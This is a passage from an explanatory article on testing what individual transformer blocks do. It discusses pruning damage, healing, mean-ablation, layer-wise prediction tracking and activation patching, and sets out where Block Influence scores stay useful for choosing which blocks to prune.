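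Removal damage can also overstate a block's contribution, because skipping a block gives later blocks inputs they never received in training. In the Mistral results of He and colleagues, removing eight feed-forward networks hurt HellaSwag performance far more than removing eight entire blocks, even though removing entire blocks takes out more of the model. The two selections may have included different blocks, but if they overlapped, the remaining attention layers may have done harm by processing states unlike those they received in training.

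Healing, a short fine-tuning after pruning, gives better evidence that much of the damage can come from this mismatch. When Gromov and colleagues cut the deepest blocks except the last, the model answered questions poorly until healing brought it level with one pruned by similarity. They consider this strong evidence that healing repaired the join between the remaining blocks rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Someone who tested only the unhealed model might have concluded that the missing blocks contained the knowledge needed to answer the questions.

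Replacing a block's update with its average over many texts is a less disruptive test than deleting it. Later blocks then receive states closer to those they usually receive, but without the information the block would have added for the current text. If deletion harms the model's performance greatly and averaging harms it little, the block mostly adds something constant, such as a shift that later blocks depend on.

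A block's importance to a task does not show what the block does, and this is clearest when the damage from removing it is negative. Removing block 23 of Mistral improves the model's accuracy on MathInstruct, but the block may do something useful for other tasks that happens to interfere with these problems.

### What deep blocks may be doing

Other methods suggest that many deep blocks refine a prediction that is already present. Hinostroza and colleagues review work by Geva and colleagues and by Lioubashevski and colleagues, who tracked the predicted token across layers. Often, a token became the most probable well before the final layer and stayed there. Lower-ranked candidates then settled one after another. Later blocks could therefore still be changing the probabilities of the alternatives, which affects perplexity much more than multiple-choice answers.

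Lad and colleagues propose a similar division into stages. Early layers combine tokens into larger units, the next ones build features, later ones turn these features into predictions, and the last ones sharpen those predictions. The stages are broad tendencies, and a single block may contribute to more than one.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* looked more directly for step-by-step reasoning in deep blocks. If each step used the result of an earlier block, models should use more depth on problems that need more steps. The paper found no evidence of this. It also trained linear maps between the hidden states of a shallow and a deep model, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. These findings weaken the idea that deep blocks are reserved for harder reasoning, although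 failing to find such steps does not rule them out.

Gahtan and colleagues stress that updates can be meaningful even when the hidden states that later layers receive are highly correlated. Among the five Qwen3.5 models they tested, those with a lower ratio of effective depth to number of layers, and so with more similar hidden states relative to their depth, scored higher on MMLU (a correlation of −0.90). Size and depth changed along with the ratio, so the similarity may not have caused the better scores. But if similar hidden states meant that layers were idle, the most capable models in this family would have the largest share of idle layers.

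### Testing a claim about a job

A claim about a block's function should specify what information the block writes, for which tokens, and how the model uses it. Researchers can then test the claim by changing that information and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

The usual method is activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For block 14 of OLMo, one could run the model on two word problems that differ in a single number, then repeat the first run with block 14's update replaced by its update from the second. If the answer changes to that of the second problem, the update carries information about the number, and the model uses it. If the model gives some other wrong answer, the replacement probably just disturbed the computation. If the answer stays the same, the 41% loss on MathInstruct must have some other explanation.

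Unlike BI, patching can also trace which later blocks use a block's output. The experimenter holds all but one of the later blocks at their original updates and lets the remaining block respond to the new vector. If the answer changes only when a particular block responds, that block probably reads the information.

Meng, Bau and colleagues used a version of this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the tokens that name a subject, so that the model could no longer recall a fact about it, and then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token recovered much of the correct answer, and the feed-forward networks in those layers contributed much of this effect. This is more specific evidence about stored knowledge than a preserved MMLU score after pruning, because it links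 particular states to particular facts.

Comparing a layer's effect across different prompts can separate functions that a single benchmark score combines. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how redundant layers relate to recognizing a task and to carrying it out. It masks the attention of one layer at a time in translation prompts that contain five examples and an instruction, only five examples, or neither. If masking a layer reduces performance mainly when the examples are the only indication of the task, that layer would be a good candidate for recognizing the task. A layer more likely helps with the translation itself if masking it does equal harm under every prompt that otherwise produces successful translations.

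Patching also has limits, because later blocks can compensate for a replaced vector as they do for a missing one, and a vector from another run may not fit the rest of the hidden state. Hase, Bansal and colleagues also found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), that the layers where this kind of tracing located a fact did not predict which layers were best to edit to change it.

### Where BI remains useful

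BI takes little compute and works well for deciding which blocks to test first. There are only 495 ways to choose 8 blocks from a shortlist of 12, few enough to test them all on a small set of examples. Testing would catch a block like OLMo's block 16, which looks dispensable by BI but is not. It would still miss good candidates left off the shortlist because of their BI scores, such as the blocks around block 10 that Sieberling and colleagues found safest to remove in several models.

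BI is also a reasonable description of geometry. It shows at what depths the hidden state changes direction, and researchers can use it to compare architectures or checkpoints on the same text.

A block's BI score is most informative when compared with two baselines: the BI that the block would have at the same depth if all updates were equally long and at right angles to the stream, and the BI of the same block in a model with random weights. If a trained block scores far below both, its update is either unusually short relative to the stream or mostly along the stream's direction. Measuring the update's length and angle separately distinguishes these cases, and patching can then test whether the model uses what the block writes.
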